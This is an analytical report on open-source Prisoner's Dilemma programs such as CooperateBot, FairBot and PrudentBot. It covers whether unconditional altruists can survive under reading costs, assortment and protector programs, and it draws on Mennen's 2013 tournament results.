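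CooperateBots bear the entire loss in these averages, because FairBots earn 2 throughout a PrudentBot invasion and PrudentBots earn more. The insurance doesn't protect the CooperateBots either. If they start at 80% of the population, a DefectBot invasion leaves them at 45%, and a PrudentBot invasion eliminates them.

### Rabbits and people

Philipps thinks the argument becomes unacceptable when it is applied to real people instead of rabbits. As policy, it would mean getting rid of careless people so that profiteers have less to live on. In his harshest example, from a time when neo-Nazis were attacking refugees in Germany, the state would remove asylum-seekers to deprive the neo-Nazis of their main target. He writes that a state that felt bound to follow such reasoning "would have given up as a moral entity".

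Philipps also doubts that exploitation is always the more rational policy. Two reciprocal cooperators distrust each other because each is ready to exploit the other, and a player who forgoes some chances to exploit may win trust that is worth more than those chances. Bargaining also takes time. Philipps cites Max Weber's observation that department stores succeeded by offering everyone the same low price, and that the practice had religious and moral origins.

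The comparison with asylum-seekers is unfair to Danielson in one respect, because the reciprocal cooperator doesn't attack anybody to starve the defectors. It refuses to cooperate with the altruists, which leads to their decline. But in the payoffs used here, that makes little difference to the altruist. CooperateBot harms no one, yet its payoff drops from 2 to −1 so that the exploiter can have 3 instead of 2.

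Gauthier's own aim may prevent him from using that fact. In *No Place to Hide*, a critique of Danielson's and Richmond Campbell's attempts to make Gauthier's rule coherent, Viminitz (1996) says that Gauthier and Danielson both wanted to justify morality without using moral concepts, by showing that nice guys finish first, though for Danielson "not necessarily the nicest guys". If that is the standard, only payoffs can count as a reason to spare the victim, not its harmlessness, and against a plain CooperateBot the payoffs favour defection. Gauthier would have to show that tolerance benefits the agent in some other way, or accept that part of morality has a different source. Philipps takes the second course and concludes that the attempt to deduce morality from rationality has failed.

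### Whether FairBot "wastes utility"

The same disagreement came up in more technical language when PrudentBot appeared. Barasz and colleagues write that FairBot "wastes utility" by cooperating with CooperateBot. CooperateBot never responds, so defecting against it provokes no retaliation and loses no future cooperation. They quote Binmore, who compared a player who can't exploit others' mistakes to a bridge expert who usually loses and explains that his play would have been correct if his opponents had played correctly.

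*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, a later workshop version of the work by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, has a section on the issue headed "Defecting Against CooperateBot", and concedes in a footnote that some people might see no great fault in FairBot. Readers who discussed the result online raised a different problem, that "waste" depends on the other entries. For example, FairBot would beat PrudentBot in a field of programs that cooperate only with FairBot. Defenders of PrudentBot replied that it makes mistakes only against complicated opponents that nobody would realistically submit. ExceptionBot is a counterexample, since it is just two lines longer than CooperateBot.

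The case for exploitation relies heavily on the example of the cold virus, to which nobody feels they owe anything. But Barasz and colleagues themselves say that one might well negotiate with a virus that could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly. They also say that if people cared about viruses as much as about their friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. They add that both points apply far better to human beings than to viruses.

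The case for exploiting a CooperateBot therefore depends largely on who receives its payoffs. If nobody does, as with the virus, exploiting it harms no one and FairBot's restraint is a waste. If a person submitted the program and receives its payoffs, that person loses 3 points each time an exploiter gains 1. An exploiter who doesn't mind this has no reason within the game to hold back. Gauthier and Danielson disagreed about whether there is a reason outside it.

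An exploiter can also have a selfish reason to cooperate with altruists, if its other opponents' moves depend on how it treats them. TitForTatBot plays whatever move its opponent plays against CooperateBot. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so TitForTatBot defects against PrudentBot, just as it does against DefectBot. FairBot, which cooperates with CooperateBot, earns 2 from TitForTatBot, while PrudentBot earns 0.

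## Whether reading the opponent is free and complete

This report has so far assumed that FairBot reads every opponent without losing any payoff and, given a large enough proof budget, without making mistakes. If reading does reduce FairBot's payoff, CooperateBot avoids that loss, and its share of the population grows as FairBot's shrinks. If FairBot reads opponents poorly, it may stop rewarding cooperation, which would leave CooperateBot without the payoffs it needs to survive.

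### What a small cost does

Let ε now stand for the payoff a program loses by running one proof search, rather than for a probability as it did with the grounded FairBot. FairBot cannot be exploited, so no reply to it earns more than 2. CooperateBot earns 2 against it without reading its opponent, while a second FairBot earns 2 − ε. CooperateBot is therefore the best reply to FairBot for any ε > 0, and a pair of FairBots is no longer a program equilibrium.

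Once the share of defectors falls below ε, selection favours CooperateBot over FairBot, whereas in the second view the mix of the two drifts neutrally. With ε at 0.01 and no defectors, the ratio of CooperateBots to FairBots doubles every 69 time units, and CooperateBots take roughly 530 time units to grow from 1% of the population to the limit of about two thirds.

Above that limit, DefectBots spread. FairBots could recover from any share above zero when there was no cost, but now they need a minimum share. In a population of only FairBots and DefectBots, a FairBot earns 2y − ε, where y is the share of FairBots, and a DefectBot earns nothing. FairBots therefore grow only if their share exceeds ε/2. In the replicator equation for these three programs, each wave of defectors is larger than the last, until one leaves too few FairBots to recover. An arbitrarily small cost thus changes the final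 state from full cooperation to full defection.

The same thing happens in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015) subtracted a small amount from Tit for Tat's payoff for having to interpret the other player's last move. Their game has no end, so the first round doesn't affect payoffs, and Tit for Tat does what FairBot does against permanent defectors and unconditional cooperators. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, almost every population ended as a mixture of Tit for Tat and unconditional cooperators when there was no deduction, but defectors took over when there was any deduction at all.

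Schlag (1993), in *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata*, had reached a similar result with a different penalty. His model reduced a player's payoff for each internal state of the machine that chose the player's moves, so Tit for Tat, which needs two states, was penalized more than an unconditional strategy, which needs one. Permanent defection was the only pure strategy that a population would return to after any small disturbance.

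### Cycles through defection

Mutation can prevent this collapse. Toupo and colleagues found that one kind of mutation is enough, from any of the three strategies to either of the others. With a suitable cost and mutation rate, both of which can be arbitrarily small, the population can settle into a permanent cycle in which Tit for Tat replaces defectors, unconditional cooperators replace Tit for Tat, and defectors replace unconditional cooperators. In one example, defectors turn into unconditional cooperators with probability 8% and Tit for Tat has a cost of 0.04. Defectors are nearly absent for most of that cycle and return in brief spikes.

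In the two cases that Toupo and colleagues describe in detail, however, the cycle exists alongside a stable state of full or nearly full defection, so the outcome depends on where the population starts. If the cost or the mutation rate is too high, defection takes over from almost any starting point. They conjecture that every pattern of mutation can produce cycles, but have checked only a few.

The cycle was known from small populations, where chance matters. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied the same three strategies, with a payoff deduction for Tit for Tat and equal mutation rates between all three. The population kept cycling, and averaged over time it could consist entirely of Tit for Tat, even though permanent defection was the only strategy that was strictly the best reply to itself and so would normally be expected to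 win.

A calculation for the program game shows how a population can spend most of its time on a strategy that it always eventually leaves. The calculation assumes 100 programs, ε = 0.01, and mutations so rare that each new program either takes over or disappears before the next one arrives. The odds that a program gains a copy from its rival, rather than losing one, are e raised to the program's payoff minus its rival's.

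| Population | Newcomer that can take over | Chance that it does | Share of time spent in this population |
|---|---|---|---|
| All FairBots | CooperateBot | 1.6% | 84% |
| All CooperateBots | DefectBot | 64% | 2% |
| All DefectBots | FairBot | 9.6% | 14% |

CooperateBot gains so little by not reading its opponent that most CooperateBots die out by chance before they can spread. DefectBot gains a whole point and takes over almost at once. A lone FairBot among DefectBots starts slightly behind but needs only a few copies to get ahead. The outcome also depends on population size. With 1,000 bots and the same penalty for reading, FairBots hold the population 73% of the time and DefectBots 26%.

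Selection favours CooperateBot over FairBot, but CooperateBot still holds the population only 1% or 2% of the time, because its spread lets DefectBot invade.

### A price for each level of proof

PrudentBot changes the cycle, because it can exploit CooperateBots long before DefectBot can. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant analyzed a game that includes PrudentBot and penalizes programs for reading their opponents. Each level of proof in a program's code subtracts ε from its payoff. CooperateBot and DefectBot lose nothing, FairBot loses ε, and PrudentBot loses 2ε, because it has to reason about what the opponent can prove in order to test how the opponent treats DefectBot. His payoffs for T, R, P and S are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so mutual defection and being exploited each give 1 more than in the default game.

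Among these four programs, the only equilibrium in which each player picks a single program is mutual DefectBot. The best reply to PrudentBot is FairBot, which gets the same cooperation with one fewer search. The best reply to FairBot is CooperateBot, and the best reply to CooperateBot or DefectBot is DefectBot. Garrabrant believes this holds for all programs that base their decisions on what is provable about their opponents, but he has not proved it.

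Mixtures do much better. Let c, f and p be the shares of CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot, with no DefectBots. On average they earn

CooperateBot: 2(c + f) = 2 − 2p

FairBot: 2 − ε

PrudentBot: 3c + 2(f + p) − 2ε = 2 + c − 2ε

In equilibrium, all three must earn the same payoff. Setting CooperateBot's payoff equal to FairBot's gives a PrudentBot share of p = ε/2, and setting FairBot's equal to PrudentBot's gives a CooperateBot share of c = ε. FairBots make up the remaining 1 − 3ε/2. At ε = 0.1, the population is 10% CooperateBots, 5% PrudentBots and 85% FairBots.

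| Program | Share | Payoff before the cost | Cost | Payoff after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 10% | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 |
| FairBot | 85% | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| PrudentBot | 5% | 2.1 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| DefectBot | 0% | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

CooperateBot persists here because its losses to PrudentBots exactly cancel what it gains by not reading its opponent. It saves 0.1 in every meeting by not reading, and loses 2 in the 5% of meetings where its opponent is a PrudentBot, an average loss of 0.1 per meeting. PrudentBot's second search lowers its payoff by another 0.1, which it recovers exactly by taking an extra point from the 10% who are CooperateBots. If CooperateBots became rarer, those extra points would no longer make up for the second search, so PrudentBots would decline and CooperateBots could grow again.

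So PrudentBots, the exploiters of the third view, help keep CooperateBots in the population. Without PrudentBots, CooperateBots would spread until DefectBots invaded. In a mixture of only CooperateBots and FairBots at this cost, PrudentBots can invade once CooperateBots exceed 11% of the population, whereas DefectBots can invade only above 47%.

Garrabrant also proved that no other program based on provability could do better against this mixture. Such a program would have to exploit CooperateBot while cooperating with FairBot, as PrudentBot does, but with only one level of proof, which is impossible. If the axioms were contradictory, FairBot would find a proof of anything and would cooperate with everybody, as CooperateBot does. A program with one level of proof could not then treat the two differently, so a proof that it does would rule out a contradiction in the axioms. PrudentBot's stronger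 proof system could then prove its own consistency, which no such system can do.

The equilibrium doesn't depend much on the details. With the default payoffs, an exploited CooperateBot loses 3 instead of 2, so PrudentBots settle at ε/3. At ε = 0.1, the population is then 10% CooperateBots, 3.3% PrudentBots and 86.7% FairBots. Readers of Garrabrant's result objected that CooperateBot should be easier to read than FairBot because its code is simpler. If reading CooperateBot were free, CooperateBots would settle at 9.1% and PrudentBots at 4.5% with Garrabrant's payoffs.

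For a cost ε between 1/4 and 1/3, one reader found a further equilibrium that includes defectors. At ε = 0.3, it consists of 50% FairBots, 30% CooperateBots, 10% PrudentBots and 10% DefectBots. Each program earns 1.6, compared with 1.7 in the mixture without defectors. When ε is above 1/3, the mixture without defectors is no longer an equilibrium, because DefectBot earns more than the programs in it.

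### The mixture does not hold still

An equilibrium does little for CooperateBot if populations move away from it. In Garrabrant's simulations they did, spiralling slowly outwards. He did not prove that this must happen, but a standard theorem on games of the rock-paper-scissors type shows that it must for these three programs. Each program can invade one of the others and dies out among the remaining one. CooperateBot invades FairBots at a rate of ε, PrudentBot invades CooperateBots at 1 − 2ε, and FairBot invades PrudentBots at ε. PrudentBot dies out among FairBots at a rate of ε, FairBot among CooperateBots at ε, and CooperateBot among PrudentBots at 2 − 2ε. The mixture is unstable if the product of the dying-out rates is larger than the product of the invasion rates. At ε = 0.1 the products are 0.018 and 0.008. The first is always larger, because CooperateBot loses 2 to PrudentBot while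 PrudentBot gains only 1 from it.

With a small ε, the simulated populations went into a large cycle from nearly all starting mixtures of the four programs. Most of the time they consisted almost entirely of FairBots. Eventually CooperateBots became common enough for PrudentBots to grow by exploiting them, then FairBots replaced the PrudentBots, and the cycle began again. DefectBots stayed very rare throughout. Garrabrant also simulated a population that newcomers join one at a time, each permanently choosing the program that would earn the most against those already there. Unless FairBots or PrudentBots were very scarce at the start, no newcomer chose DefectBot.

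This cycle is far better than the one through DefectBot, since FairBots and PrudentBots cooperate with each other throughout. But it is more fragile than the simulations suggest. According to the same theorem, each circuit brings the rarer programs closer to zero. In a finite population, the last PrudentBot may then disappear by chance, and DefectBots can invade after the next rise of CooperateBots. A steady supply of new PrudentBots would prevent this. A population that starts with nearly all DefectBots stays that way, because the few programs that read their opponents rarely meet each other and can't make up the payoff they lose by reading.

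### Programs that see only a blur

Reading can also be incomplete, even if it takes little effort. Suppose FairBot can read only a fraction q of its opponents and defects against the rest. With the default payoffs, CooperateBot then earns 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 from a FairBot, while DefectBot earns nothing, so CooperateBot does better only if q exceeds 1/3. If FairBot instead cooperates with the opponents it can't read, CooperateBot earns 2 and DefectBot earns 3(1 − q), so CooperateBot again does better only if q exceeds 1/3. The threshold is the same because, in both cases, cooperating lowers a program's own payoff by 1 and changes FairBot's move, for a gain of 3, only when FairBot can read the program.

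Duclaux and colleagues studied a more general kind of incomplete reading, using the same library of eight programs as in their simulation with full transparency. Each program receives a list of probabilities in place of its opponent's code. The list spreads some of the probability over programs that resemble the real opponent, and spreads it more widely when the signal is more blurred.

Each situation has two parameters, a transparency level and a caution parameter. The transparency level is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average. It is 0 if the signal is unrelated to the opponent and 1 if it identifies the opponent exactly. With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is 3 bits, so a level of 0.48 leaves about 1.56 bits, roughly as much as a choice among three equally likely candidates. The caution parameter is the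 probability a program requires before it cooperates. At 0.8, FairBot cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least 80%. FairBot can then be exploited, since the real opponent may be one of the others.

At a caution of 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome when transparency is 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. The threshold depends on how cautious the programs are and on what the signal blurs. Duclaux and colleagues measured the resemblance between two programs both by behaviour, counting the opponents against which they make different moves, and by the structure of their code.

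| Caution | Transparency needed, resemblance by behaviour | Transparency needed, resemblance by code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A program with a caution of 1 cooperates only if it is certain that its opponent isn't DefectBot, so it needs complete transparency. If it can't read the opponent completely, some probability of DefectBot remains and it refuses to cooperate.

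Below the threshold, every simulated population ended in mutual defection except in a few narrow ranges, which means that CooperateBot had almost disappeared. Its code is no harder to recognise than before. It is also the easiest program in the library to tell from DefectBot by behaviour, since the two make different moves against all eight opponents, while FairBot and DefectBot differ against only three. But CooperateBot needs the payoffs it gets from conditional cooperators to survive. When they can no longer identify enough cooperators to cooperate themselves, it loses those payoffs, and DefectBots exploit it as they would in a population with no readers.

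In the exceptional ranges, such as transparency between 0.13 and 0.15 at a caution of 0.8, populations cycled among CupodBot, FairBot, EBot and TitForTatBot without settling, and about a fifth of meetings led to mutual cooperation. CooperateBot was not part of the cycle. Above the threshold, the results show how much a population cooperates, but not how many CooperateBots it contains.

The single threshold also depends on the study's default assumption about proof lengths. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but at the higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear in separate ranges of low transparency.

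Revealing more about a program does not help if its move stays hidden. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always swap their program for one that looks the same to the opponent but makes whichever move they like, the possible equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection. A signal might identify a program's author and exact length, yet fail to distinguish CooperateBot from a DefectBot of the same length by the same author. Opponents would then have to treat the two alike, and DefectBot would earn 1 more than CooperateBot in every meeting.

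## Whether anyone pairs up with, protects or rewards altruists

DefectBot's lead of 1 over CooperateBot depends on random matching. That lead can shrink or reverse under assortment, the biologists' term for meeting one's own kind more often than would happen by chance.

### Meeting one's own kind

Suppose a program meets its own kind with probability r and a randomly chosen member of the population otherwise. Let c be CooperateBot's share, and let DefectBots make up the rest. Their average payoffs are

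CooperateBot: 2r + (1 − r)(3c − 1)

DefectBot: (1 − r) × 3c

CooperateBot's lead over DefectBot is 2r − (1 − r), or 3r − 1, so it does better whenever r exceeds 1/3, however rare or common it is. At r = 1/2, it grows from 1% of the population to 99% in about 18 time units.

The threshold of 1/3 is the cost of cooperating, 1, divided by the benefit to the other player, 3. This condition is known as Hamilton's rule, after the biologist William Hamilton, who derived it in the 1960s for animals that help their relatives, with r as genetic relatedness. Ale, Brown and Sullivan (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation*, derive it from a payoff table much like the one here. They point out that relatives tend to meet one another, but that the rule depends only on who meets whom, whether or not they are related.

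A larger benefit now helps CooperateBot against DefectBot, which it doesn't do under random matching. If cooperating gave the other player 30 instead of 3, r would only have to exceed 1/30.

CooperateBot can't produce assortment itself, because it doesn't read code and so can't choose partners by their code. Letting the other players choose doesn't help either. Players who submit DefectBot or PrudentBot would pick CooperateBots, because defecting against one earns 3. A player who submits FairBot earns 2 from a CooperateBot, a PrudentBot or another FairBot, and so has no reason to prefer one over the others.

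So assortment has to come from the way a population is arranged. In *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (Murase, Hilbe and Baek, 2022), for example, people play only within their own group. Networks can have a similar effect if players copy their neighbours. Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues found in 2006 that cooperators can win on a network if the benefit of cooperating divided by its cost exceeds the average number of neighbours. They assumed weak selection, and that neighbours compete for the place of an individual that dies. A ratio of 3 is enough on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, but not on a square grid, where everyone has four.

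A program game that anyone can enter from anywhere has no neighbourhoods, so I expect r to be close to zero unless the organiser deliberately matches similar programs.

### Conditional cooperators meet their own kind too

FairBots also earn 2 from one another, so they gain as much from assortment as CooperateBots do. FairBot's lead over CooperateBot is the defectors' share d under random matching and (1 − r)d under assortment, so it shrinks as r rises but never turns negative. With defectors held at 1% and r at 1/2, the ratio of CooperateBots to FairBots halves every 139 time units, compared with every 69 under random matching.

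Assortment helps CooperateBot mainly by removing defectors sooner. In the earlier mixture of 45% CooperateBots, 45% FairBots and 10% DefectBots, the ratio of CooperateBots to FairBots falls by 18% before the DefectBots die out if matching is random, but by only 4% if r = 1/2.

Assortment hurts DefectBots because they earn nothing from each other, but it is nearly useless against PrudentBots, which earn 2 from each other. When PrudentBots are rare among CooperateBots, they earn 2r + 3(1 − r) = 3 − r, which is more than the CooperateBots' 2 for every r below 1. PrudentBots can therefore invade unless programs meet only their own kind.

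A little assortment helps conditional cooperators much more than unconditional ones. If reading the opponent's code lowers a program's payoff by ε per meeting, rare FairBots can't invade a population of DefectBots under random matching, because they hardly ever meet each other. With assortment r, they earn 2r − ε, so they spread if r exceeds ε/2. For ε = 0.01, FairBots need r above 0.5%, whereas CooperateBots would need 33%.

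Ale and colleagues found the same pattern for a version of Tit for Tat that recognises a partner's strategy with probability w and cooperates with strangers. With the payoffs used here, rare players of this strategy can invade defectors if

2r > (1 − r)(1 − w)

If they recognise nobody, they need an r above 1/3, just like CooperateBot. If they recognise half their partners, 1/5 is enough.

Simulations of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma point the same way. In *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (2012), van Veelen, García, David Rand and Martin Nowak let mutation produce any strategy that a finite automaton can play. Repetition alone did not keep cooperation stable, but adding a small amount of population structure produced a high average level of cooperation.

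Assortment also lets a population of FairBots contain more CooperateBots before DefectBots can spread. If CooperateBots make up a share c of the population, a rare DefectBot earns (1 − r) × 3c, so it can't spread while c is below 2/(3(1 − r)). This limit is 67% without assortment, 74% at r = 0.1 and 100% at r = 1/3. CooperateBots could drift closer to the higher limit, but selection wouldn't favour the increase.

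### Defecting against exploiters

Since assortment can't stop PrudentBot, altruists need some other program to make exploiting them unprofitable. TitForTatBot does this by cooperating with opponents that cooperate with CooperateBot and defecting against those that defect against it.

Let c, f and t be the shares of CooperateBot, FairBot and TitForTatBot in a population without defectors, where all three earn 2. If FairBot can verify EBot's cooperation, a rare EBot, which exploits CooperateBot and cooperates with the other two, earns

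3c + 2f − t = 2 + c − 3t

This gives the limit mentioned earlier, of three CooperateBots for every TitForTatBot.

PrudentBot is harder to keep out than EBot. It finds no proof that TitForTatBot will cooperate, so it defects and earns 0, whereas EBot earns −1. PrudentBot's average payoff is 2 + c − 2t, so one TitForTatBot can protect only two CooperateBots.

The outcome beyond these limits also depends on the exploiter. The table shows the replicator equation's results when FairBots start at 30% and the exploiter starts from a tiny share. FairBots make up the rest of the population afterwards.

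| CooperateBots before | TitForTatBots before | After EBot arrives | After PrudentBot arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | No change | No change |
| 50% | 20% | No change | 19% CooperateBots, 14% TitForTatBots |
| 60% | 10% | 31% CooperateBots, 22% TitForTatBots | 25% PrudentBots, no CooperateBots or TitForTatBots |

EBots always die out eventually if there are any TitForTatBots. Every EBot cooperates with TitForTatBot, which defects and gets a payoff of 3. TitForTatBots therefore increase relative to both FairBots and CooperateBots until they are common enough to make exploitation unprofitable.

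PrudentBots have the opposite effect. TitForTatBot earns 0 from a PrudentBot, while FairBot earns 2, so protecting altruists is expensive. Let s be PrudentBot's share added up over time. The number of CooperateBots per FairBot shrinks by a factor of e^(−3s), and the number of TitForTatBots per FairBot by a factor of e^(−2s). If these numbers start at C and T, the number of PrudentBots per FairBot is

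(C/3)(1 − e^(−3s)) − T(1 − e^(−2s))

plus its tiny starting value. When C is between 2T and 3T, this rises and then returns to zero, so PrudentBots disappear while some altruists are left. In the table's middle row, PrudentBots never exceed about 1.4% of the population, yet they stay long enough to reduce CooperateBots from 50% to 19%. When C is above 3T, PrudentBots last until both the altruists and their protectors have gone.

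Protection also tends to weaken in periods without exploiters. TitForTatBot has to run its opponent's code, and if this lowers its payoff by 0.01 per meeting, CooperateBots gain on TitForTatBots during these periods. Starting from equal numbers, CooperateBots outnumber TitForTatBots two to one after 69 time units, when PrudentBot becomes able to invade, and three to one after 110, when EBot does too.

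### Would anyone write a protector?

TitForTatBot is easy to write because it needs no proof search and no copy of its own code. In 2013, Alex Mennen announced a tournament for programs that could read each other's source code, and his example of a valid entry was a program of this kind.

At least one entrant changed a program because it might meet such protectors. In the discussion of Mennen's *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results* (2013), the entrant said that an early design exploited CooperateBot, but that this would make "all justicebots" defect. The entrant removed the exploiting clause, then regretted it on learning that three people had submitted CooperateBots. Protectors can thus help altruists before any games are played, if programmers expect protectors to take part.

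Another entry in the same tournament cooperated with the three CooperateBots and defected against everyone else, so it could pass TitForTatBot's test without being cooperative in general. Its author reasoned that anyone who tried it twice against something other than CooperateBot would notice that it was "a jerk". The entry had the highest average score when one reader ran the tournament another 100 times.

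Against a program like this, TitForTatBot's test still protects the altruists, who get 2. But TitForTatBot cooperates and earns −1, while FairBot would defect and earn 0. An exploiter could also cooperate only with the exact CooperateBot that TitForTatBot uses in its test, and defect against an altruist whose code has one extra space. The test would then protect neither that altruist nor TitForTatBot.

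Barasz and colleagues define JustBot as a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. This test does not protect altruists, because PrudentBot passes it, and JustBot will cooperate with PrudentBot however many altruists PrudentBot exploits. Against opponents that decide by what they can prove about behaviour, JustBot makes the same moves as FairBot. It can do worse than FairBot against opponents that compare source code, since a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact code will exploit JustBot.

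JustBot would protect altruists if its test used CooperateBot instead of FairBot. It would then be a version of TitForTatBot that searches for a proof instead of running its opponent. Barasz and colleagues would not expect JustBot to arise naturally, but people preparing for a tournament did think of the simpler TitForTatBot.

### A mixture that is half altruists

OBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate even with DefectBot, so it cooperates with the altruist CooperateBot but defects against FairBot. OBot itself defects against DefectBot, so two OBots defect against each other.

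The table shows how the payoffs balance in the equilibrium of CooperateBot, OBot and EBot that Duclaux and colleagues found. The last two rows show what DefectBot and FairBot would earn if they entered the mixture.

| Program | From CooperateBot (1/2) | From OBot (1/3) | From EBot (1/6) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1.5 |
| OBot | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| EBot | 3 | −1 | 2 | 1.5 |
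| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| FairBot | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

The other three programs in the library would earn less than 1.5, so nobody can gain by switching. EBot exploits CooperateBot in one out of six meetings, but CooperateBot still makes up half the population.

OBots keep EBots in check. Without OBots, EBots would replace the CooperateBots, because they earn 3 from each CooperateBot and cooperate among themselves. OBots earn 3 from every EBot, so they become more common when EBots do. CooperateBots in turn gain on OBots, because OBots earn nothing from each other. If these were the only three programs, the mixture would be stable, and a population slightly off these proportions would spiral back to them.

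The two programs in the last rows cause the trouble. FairBot earns the same as OBot from each program in the mixture, but it earns 2 from another FairBot, where OBot would earn 0. So once a few FairBots have appeared, they do better than OBots and spread.

This depends on the default assumption that FairBot can't verify EBot's cooperation and so exploits it. If FairBot can verify it and cooperates back, FairBot averages only 1.33 and can't invade. DefectBot can still invade. A few DefectBots lower CooperateBot's payoff, the proportions of the other programs shift, and all three then earn slightly less than DefectBot.

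Unsurprisingly, no simulated population settled at this equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues estimate with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.4% of populations would do so from random starting points. The equilibrium exists in all four program libraries they studied, but programs must read each other more accurately to sustain it than to sustain full cooperation. When programs require 80% certainty before they cooperate, full cooperation becomes possible at a transparency of 0.48, and this mixture only at 0.71.

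OBot and EBot both came from Mennen's tournament, so somebody has written a program that rewards altruists. It is hard to find a good reason to reward them the way OBot does. OBot gives up a point against every CooperateBot and gets no cooperation from other OBots in exchange. Another entrant called OBot's conditions for defecting "very confused".

### A reward that pays for itself

Barasz and colleagues mention patching CliqueBot with a list of approved programs, though they find this inelegant. Putting CooperateBot on that list would be a sounder way to reward altruists.

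```
ListBot(opponent):
    if opponent's code is identical to mine
       or to CooperateBot's:
        return C
    return D
```

ListBots and CooperateBots all earn 2. ListBot defects against any other program, and that program earns at most 3 against CooperateBot, so it averages at most 3c, where c is the share of CooperateBots in the population. As long as c is below two thirds, no other program can invade, including PrudentBot.

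A player can't profit by removing CooperateBot from the list either. The edited program would get 3 from each altruist, but every ListBot would defect against it because its text would no longer match theirs. ListBots therefore enforce cooperation with CooperateBot among themselves, which OBots do not.

This is the strongest support for altruists that I can construct, but it has serious weaknesses. CooperateBots can drift past two thirds of the population, as they can among FairBots, and they would be pushed there if reading code lowered a program's payoff at all. An altruist whose code differs from the listed version by one space gets nothing. ListBot also defects against FairBot, so it can't spread where FairBots are already established. It would have to be common from the start, which would require many players to agree on its exact text and on which altruists to list.

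## What tournaments and language-model experiments show

Theorists designed most of the programs discussed so far to illustrate a point. In tournaments, people write programs to win, and some researchers have asked language models to do the same.

### Twenty-one programs in 2013

Mennen's 2013 tournament had 21 entries, written in the programming language Scheme. Each program read the code of each of the other 20 and played a single Prisoner's Dilemma against it, with payoffs T, R, P and S of 3, 2, 1 and 0. A program that crashed or took longer than ten seconds earned what a cooperator would have earned, and its opponent earned what it would have earned against a defector. Mennen chose this rule so that nobody would gain from a crash.

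If every program had cooperated, each would have scored 40. The winner, by Margaret Sy, scored 39, and the next two scored 38 and 36. According to *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results*, all three ignored their opponents' code and chose their moves at random, with Sy's program defecting 80% of the time.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) cites this as a sign that program analysis was fragile. But the result of a single run with several random programs depends heavily on luck. When one reader ran the same 21 programs another 100 times, two programs that did examine their opponents performed best.

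| Program | Score in the tournament | Average over 100 reruns | Move against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn's | 33 | 37.1 | C |
| selbram's | 34 | 36.2 | D |
| Margaret Sy's | 39 | 35.0 | D in 80% of games |
| BloodyShrimp's | 34 | 34.4 | C |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT's | 36 | 32.5 | D in 50% of games |
| rpglover64's | 38 | 32.0 | D in 50% of games |
| caa's (later studied as OBot) | 32 | 31.1 | C |
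| Three CooperateBots | 24, 26 and 28 | 26.1 | C |

The three CooperateBots behaved identically, so their scores in the tournament differed only by luck. In the reruns they finished 16th to 18th, with 26.1 points compared with a field average of 29.5. If programs had reproduced in proportion to these scores, the CooperateBots' share would have fallen from 14.3% to 12.6% in one generation.

CooperateBot earns 2 points from an opponent that cooperates and none from one that defects, so its score of 26.1 means that about 13 of its 20 opponents cooperated. The three random programs and the one by selbram account for nearly three of the seven defections. selbram had meant to write a program that copied its opponent's predicted move, with an extra check to make it defect against CooperateBots and random programs, but it defected against everyone.

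In the scored run, Sy's program defected against all three CooperateBots and took 9 of its 39 points from them. If it had cooperated with them, it would have scored 36 and finished behind rpglover64's program. selbram's program also ranked above BloodyShrimp's because of the CooperateBots. It averaged 1.8 points more overall, but it took 9 points from the CooperateBots while BloodyShrimp's took 6. Without those games, BloodyShrimp's would have been 1.2 points ahead. This fits Danielson's claim that altruists support the players who exploit them.

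Quinn wrote the program mentioned earlier that cooperated only with CooperateBots, as a disguise, and was irritated to find that three people had submitted a CooperateBot. Cooperating with all three instead of defecting lost Quinn 3 points. Quinn gained 2 points from each program that fell for the disguise, because it cooperated when it would otherwise have defected, so Quinn needed to fool at least two programs to come out ahead.

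### The bet on being spared

One of the entrants who submitted a CooperateBot had noticed in the pre-tournament discussion that people were working harder on enforcing mutual cooperation than on exploiting others. They guessed that the other programs would cooperate with a CooperateBot but might fail to cooperate with each other.

Both guesses were largely right. About two thirds of opponents did cooperate, and the field scored far less than 40. The bet failed because defecting scored even better. Let a be the fraction of opponents that cooperate with CooperateBot, and b the fraction that cooperate with a program that always defects. With the tournament's payoffs, CooperateBot averages 2a per game and the defector averages 1 + 2b, so CooperateBot does better only if a − b exceeds 1/2. In the reruns, a was 0.65, and b was 0.40 for selbram's program, a good stand-in for DefectBot. The difference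 was 0.25, half of what CooperateBot needed.

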